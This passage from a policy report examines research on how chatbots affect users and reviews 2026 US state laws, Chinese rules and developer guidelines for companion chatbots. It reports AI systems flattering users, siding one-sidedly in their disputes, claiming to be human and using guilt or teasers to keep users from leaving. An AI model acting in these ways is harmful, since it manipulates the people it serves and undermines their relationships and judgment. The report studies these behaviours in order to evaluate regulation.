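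There is some evidence that models reduce variety. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 real survey respondents and found that the models' answers were less diverse than the respondents' own. In Ko and Geiping's debates between models, a model talking to its own copy also settled into a characteristic style, whatever the topic.

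These experiments concern what models write. They don't show that people who use chatbots come to write or think more alike. Showing that would require comparing a group of people who had used chatbots with a group who hadn't. Users may also reject a dull suggestion, combine it with their own ideas, or ask for alternatives.

### Do flattering chatbots make other people seem worse?

Nora might find her friends less satisfying after two weeks of easy sympathy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim and colleagues, reports five experiments with 3,075 people. In one, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. The flattering chatbot's users expected to need slightly more effort to feel understood (0.18 standard deviations). They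 were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the situation enough.

The longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They spent no less time with others, and the two groups did not differ in emotional well-being. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

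The difference in satisfaction is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small for one person but could matter across a population. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve and 5% of people are so dissatisfied that they need help. If everyone's satisfaction fell by 0.2 standard deviations, that share would rise to 7.4%. In a population of 100 million, another 2.4 million people would need help, though hardly any of them could tell that a chatbot was the reason.

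This calculation assumes that everyone uses a chatbot as flattering as the one in the experiment, which was instructed to support the user's views. The experiment also cannot show whether people would have been more satisfied without any chatbot, because the group that used none completed only the first and last surveys, while the researchers measured social satisfaction during the three weeks. The finding about effort comes from a single conversation and concerns what people expected, so it does not show that real conversations with friends became harder.

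In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot. This makes it somewhat less likely that ordinary flattery turned Nora against Eva, although Nora's conversations went on for two weeks. It also supports the suspicion that the disapproving chatbot used for comparison caused part of the effect in the *Science* experiments.

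People may still choose a flattering chatbot. When 500 participants tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The power to persuade can also do good. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it using evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In an experiment cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Boissin and colleagues found the same when people thought they were talking to a human, so much of the effect seems to come from the arguments themselves.

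Other false beliefs have been harder to change. Australian researchers found that conversations with ChatGPT had small, inconsistent effects on climate sceptics, and that these effects tended to fade, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased. A chatbot seen as favouring one party may therefore be least able to correct the other party's supporters.

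Like the harms, these benefits are hard to generalize to ordinary life. The chatbots had instructions to challenge a false belief, and the participants had agreed to a conversation. Someone convinced of a conspiracy may never ask for opposing evidence, and a sycophantic chatbot might agree with them. A library or health service could offer conversations that challenge false beliefs, but it would first have to persuade people to use them.

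### What has anyone measured in a whole population?

Surveys such as Pew's measure how many people use chatbots. The effects on society described here are mostly inferences from smaller studies:

| Possible effect | What researchers have measured | What they would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Opinions and voting intentions of study participants, sometimes a month later | A change in how an electorate votes |
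| A common slant | Models' replies to the same questions or tasks | Users adopting the slant |
| Sameness | How varied models' answers are | People's own ideas and writing becoming more alike |
| Weaker relationships | Participants' satisfaction over three weeks | Fewer or worse friendships among the public |
| Fewer false beliefs | Participants' beliefs before and after a conversation | Conspiracy theories becoming less common |

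The evidence is strongest for persuasion, because experiments have repeatedly shown that conversations with chatbots change people's opinions. The evidence for a common slant and for sameness is about the models, not the people who use them.

It is hard to tell from population trends whether chatbots harm society, because loneliness or political division may change for many reasons. Comparing users with non-users is also difficult in a country where most people use chatbots, since those who avoid them probably differ in other ways. Giving a new version to a random half of users would help, but it would miss effects on people like Eva, and users in the two halves would influence each other.

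A company could instead introduce a less flattering model in some randomly chosen cities a few months before others. Independent researchers could then survey residents of both groups of cities, including people who don't use the chatbot, about their relationships and opinions. The researchers would need many cities to detect a small effect, and the company would have to agree in advance to let them publish whatever they found.

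## Which rules reach the conversation itself, and do they work?

In 2026, several US states passed rules about what a chatbot may write to its users, and China introduced its own. The large developers have also written instructions for their models. Such rules can govern four things. Some require notices, such as a label that identifies the chatbot as AI. Some restrict features, such as memory or rewards for coming back. Others restrict replies, for instance by forbidding a chatbot to claim that it is human. A rule could also govern effects on users, by requiring a company to find out whether people become more dependent or isolated and to act on what it finds.

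Rules that require notices are the most common, but the label experiments suggest that notices do little for people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Rules on features and replies regulate the conversation much more directly. In the United States, however, these rules mostly protect minors, and most take effect in 2027, so nobody can have measured their effects yet.

### What twelve states require

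Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require providers to notify users that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also give minors extra protection.

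The laws differ in which products they cover. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The bill requires all three, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that never asks such questions. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) applies to any system that gives human-like replies and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". That probably includes Nora's chatbot with its memory switched on. But as an adult, she would get only a repeated notice, a crisis protocol, and an honest answer if she asked whether it was human.

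Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, and Connecticut has a similar rule. This rule is the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to ask the chatbot whether it is human. When Phillips asked seven chatbots, only one plainly said no.

Washington also lists eight manipulative techniques that operators must try to stop their chatbots from using on minors, including excessive praise meant to create attachment and encouragement to hide things from parents. Connecticut's list is nearly the same. Oregon's is shorter, but it includes reward systems meant to keep a minor chatting. In all three states, a chatbot may not simulate distress when a minor wants to leave.

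These bans address the emotional appeals that De Freitas and colleagues found on real apps, but perhaps not the most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing". Oregon's rule on goodbyes covers simulated distress and attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, so a chatbot could apparently still hint at a secret to keep the user talking. Washington and Connecticut also restrict statements designed to discourage users from taking a break, which may cover such hints.

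Oregon's law goes further on crises. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral to a helpline, the operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next. Connecticut has a similar requirement. Under a law that required only referrals, the 100 or more that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would count as successes. However, Oregon's act does not define the clinical practices, and clinicians developed theirs for situations in which they can see the patient and call someone.

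### Connecticut's missing test

Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) allows an operator to offer a companion chatbot to minors if the operator has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent listed harmful behaviour. The law has a reputation for being much stricter. In May 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) quoted a provision, absent from the enacted text, that barred companions for minors if it was reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful behaviour. Tobey and colleagues still described the law that way in September.

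The difference matters because a language model picks its words partly by chance and gives some probability to almost any continuation, so nearly every chatbot is capable of praising a child too much. Suppose one reply in 100,000 encourages a minor to keep a secret from their parents. Under the "capable of" test, the company could hardly offer the product to minors. Under the enacted test, the product is lawful if the company's precautions meet industry standards, which is more practical but lets the industry decide what is good enough. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user's side, so a company could arguably meet the standard on praise with a chatbot that flatters about as much as the others.

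The main laws that go beyond notices differ in how much they require and who can enforce them. Individuals can sue under the California, Oregon and Washington laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Law | What operators must do about the listed behaviour towards minors | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Take reasonable measures against it | Individuals and the state, under consumer protection law |
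| Oregon | Take reasonable measures against it | Individuals, for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Connecticut | Have measures that meet or exceed industry standards | The attorney general only |
| New York, S9051B (October 2026) | Not provide it | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |

Colorado is still working out what its law requires. The state's draft rules require the AI notice to stay visible to minors throughout an on-screen conversation, according to *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The attorney general's office revised the draft in October and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that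 such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York went furthest. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

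New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not anyone sells it as a companion. It exempts customer service, research tools and technical help only if the system cannot respond on other subjects, so it covers a homework helper that can also chat about a bad day.

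Some of the twelve features have few defenders, such as output that promotes suicide, encourages secrecy or describes sexually explicit conduct. Others are part of how chatbots ordinarily converse. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user
- present anything as its own opinion, even if the user asks for one
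- flatter the user
- bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote
- use what the user disclosed about their health or personal matters more than twelve hours ago, or in any earlier session

The January version of the New York State Senate bill would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", and would have banned flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The enacted law drops the pronoun ban, but its ban on flattery no longer has that condition.

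Suppose Nora were 16 and lived in New York. Her chatbot's praise for a "brave step" would probably count as flattery. Its steady sympathy might count as sycophancy, a word the law uses but does not define. No rule would require the chatbot to ask how the dinner looked to Eva. The memory rule would probably change the conversation more. On day 14, the chatbot could not use the stored note or the grievances from earlier sessions, so it might well suggest a calm talk again, as it did on day 1.

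None of the other state laws described here limits the conversation history in this way. The evidence for such limits is mixed. Longer histories made models worse at discouraging self-harm in tests by Moore and colleagues, but helped several models recognise illness in the test by Sterna and colleagues. The New York law makes no exception for safety. If a teenager writes about suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks about medication on Tuesday, the chatbot might not be allowed to connect the two. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats a milder example from FPF, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy, asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it, and may get no warning.

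The law applies to features that produce the banned output "at any point" in an interaction, and it has no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions. A company that sends a million replies a day to minors in New York, one in 1,000 of them flattering, would face a maximum penalty of $25 million a day if each flattering reply counted as a violation. A court would be unlikely to impose that, and it could decide that one stray reply is not a "design feature", the term the law uses.

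Operators must treat every user as a minor until an accepted method shows otherwise. A user's own statement of age counts only if they say they are under 18. Companies must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and must generally delete the information immediately after the check. The real Nora, an adult, could pass such a check in a few minutes, and then none of the twelve restrictions would protect her.

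### Rules for adults in China

China's rules on human-like AI services reach adults as well. The draft the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to watch for signs of dependence and extreme emotion, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave a companion chatbot. Because these provisions address the user's state as well as the wording of replies, they come closer to governing effects on users than anything in the American laws above.

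The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and some platforms responded by removing companions from adults as well as minors. A company may find it cheaper to withdraw a product than to monitor how attached each customer has become. The withdrawals do not show whether users became less dependent or moved to another service.

South Korea's national principles of August 2026 also address over-reliance but, unlike China's rules, are not binding.

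### What developers tell their own models

The developers' rules cover adults everywhere, so on paper they protect Nora better than any of the American laws. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or change position just to agree with them. It also forbids steering people through manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage on supporting users' ties to other people, which aims to prevent isolation and emotional reliance.

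Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should not flatter users or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is close to what this report calls self-direction. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find other support. The constitution also includes a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

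The evidence on how well models follow these rules is mixed. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 broke a rule the company had already written, but GPT-5.4 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on the excerpts from delusional users' chats. The conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found Claude calling users' partners "toxic" date from shortly before the constitution appeared. These results describe the models' behavior but can't show how much the written rules contributed to it, because nobody trained an otherwise identical model without them.

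Research on training gives some idea of how a written rule might come to affect a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model at Anthropic to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone is very different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

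If flattery works the same way, training a chatbot on a few hundred family quarrels will teach it to pass tests about family quarrels, while teaching it why one-sided sympathy can hurt people might also help it handle a user's dispute with a landlord. This is a guess, because the test measured how a model acts in fictional dilemmas, not how it affects a person over two weeks. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) is also cautious, writing in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

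### What would show that a rule works?

Most of the laws produce reports that don't show whether the rules work. Oregon and Washington, for example, require operators to publish how many crisis referrals they made in a year. The hypothetical detector described earlier flagged 135 of 100,000 users correctly and 999 by mistake. If each flag led to one referral, it would produce 1,134 referrals. A better detector that found the same 135 people but made a tenth as many mistakes would produce about 235. The published figure would fall by about four fifths, and a reader might conclude that the company was neglecting users in crisis.

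Colorado has left room for better reporting. Operators must report whatever the attorney general considers necessary to judge the "efficacy and reliability" of their safeguards, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The attorney general could ask for the share of flags that were mistaken, or for results from long test conversations. The reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027, as FPF notes. California's new law requires companies to assess the risks to children, show how they addressed those risks and submit to an independent audit, as Levy reports. Even if an audit establishes that a company followed its procedures, someone still has to check whether children are better off as a result.

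Because the state laws take effect at different times, researchers could cheaply test whether they work by surveying teenagers in states with and without a new law, before and after January 2027, about their sleep, friendships and chatbot use. The comparison would fail if companies gave every American the strictest version of their chatbots. In *SB 5 in Five*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects a similar effect within Connecticut, where the hourly notices for minors could become the default for adults too. Researchers would therefore have to record which version each state's users received.

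The experiments described in earlier sections already suggest which requirements are worth trying. In the table, explainability comes under transparency.

| Principle | Usual requirement | What it lets through | A requirement for the whole conversation | Evidence that this would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A notice that this is AI | A hidden instruction to persuade, or reasons made up afterwards | Disclose what the operator has told the chatbot to achieve | Good for persuasion: disclosure halved the shift in opinion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. It would not reveal unintended flattery. |
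| Predictability | Good scores on single test messages | Failures that appear only after many messages | Test long conversations before every release | Indirect: longer histories made some failures more common in tests by Moore and colleagues. Benefit to users not shown. |
| Accountability | Logs, a complaints form and a manager in charge | Harm that no single reply caused | Publish the results of long tests and let outsiders check them | Too early to say: the new reports and audits have yet to show results. |
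| Fairness | The same replies for users with different names | One-sided help against an absent person, and harm to a few users in crisis | Test both sides of a quarrel, and score users in crisis separately | Partial: Conlon and Schwardmann's method detects a slant. Nobody in their study had a family quarrel to resolve. |
| Privacy | Consent and a delete button | A confidence that resurfaces in the wrong place | Use each fact only where it fits the terms on which the user shared it | Mixed: strict filtering stopped irrelevant intrusions in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, but lost most of the useful memories. |
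| Control | Settings and a way to close the window | Appeals that keep people from leaving | Accept a goodbye at once, and let users set limits in advance | Good for goodbyes: appeals kept people chatting in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Those experiments measured minutes, not months, and did not test limits. |

Requiring chatbots to accept a goodbye is the best candidate for an immediate rule. It is simple to test, takes almost nothing away from users, and would be as useful to adults as to children. The memory requirement is the least ready because of what strict filtering loses.

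### Where does flattery begin?

Companies object that they cannot obey rules this vague. The trade association CCIA (2026) opposed an early version of New York's bill, arguing that nobody can objectively determine when a reply puts flattery ahead of safety. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of the enacted categories remain broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents in the state instead consider duties to take "reasonable measures" too weak.

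A company that faces a $25,000 penalty for each act of flattery, when the law doesn't define flattery, has a strong incentive to make its chatbot curt until the term is clarified. The attorney general of New York can issue regulations that explain the law's terms. Courts can also clarify vague duties, which are common in law, as they have done over many years with drivers' duty to take reasonable care.

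The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls for testable requirements based on concrete product features. This is clearly right for some behaviour, because a regulator can hold a few hundred conversations and check whether a chatbot claims to be human or begs a child to stay. Flattery is harder to test, though submitting both sides of the same quarrel to see whether the chatbot sides with both would catch the worst cases. But companies will train for a precise test, and in *Teaching Claude Why*, models trained on cases similar to the test's did no better on separate audits. A regulator would do better to publish the standard and a few examples, keep most of the test conversations secret, and replace them regularly.

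### Could the rules take away help that people need?

*A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that the bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". Adults may reasonably resent a government that decides how affectionate their software can be. The state laws mostly avoid this problem by restricting only what minors receive. New York's law still restricts some adults, because anyone who refuses its age check gets the children's version. The adults most likely to refuse may include those who came to a chatbot for privacy.

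For children, the worry is that they will lose useful support. In June, CCIA warned that New York's bill would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing and special education tools that motivate learners through emotion, and could push minors towards unregulated services abroad. CCIA is an industry group with an obvious interest in making this argument, but the bill's wording does put some useful support at risk. A chatbot that plays a living character in a child's story could break the rule on fictional characters. Brinsa cites another of FPF's examples, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A regulator might call that flattery, even though a frightened child might need to hear it.

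The experiments on warmth give some support to each side. An engaging voice did not make ChatGPT users more dependent for the same amount of use, but training models to be warm made them less accurate. A law could allow a chatbot to be kind and still stop it from claiming feelings, feigning hurt or discouraging a child from talking to an adult. Washington's list comes fairly close to this. New York's list may make chatbots safer or only make them colder, and we could find out only by comparing children in the two states.

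### Who writes the definitions?

The most intense lobbying is over which products the rules cover. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, an NPR investigation (McQue, September 2026), reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A definition can exempt a product without weakening any of the duties in the law. Oregon's three-part definition, for example, leaves out many general-purpose chatbots, although people confide in those too.

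Narrow definitions can also have a legitimate purpose, since a program that answers questions about parking permits doesn't need a suicide protocol. Companies also don't always succeed in getting definitions narrowed. In New York, The Business Council (2026) complained that an early version of S9051 covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface, but the enacted law kept almost the same definition under a new name.

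Connecticut's law exempts a company that supplies a model to another business, to the extent that the supplier does not alone determine how the product is used. When the developer and the operator are separate companies, the law's duties therefore fall on the operator, which can change the system prompt, add filters and check ages. The exemption matters more for flattery because sycophancy comes largely from training, which only the developer can change.
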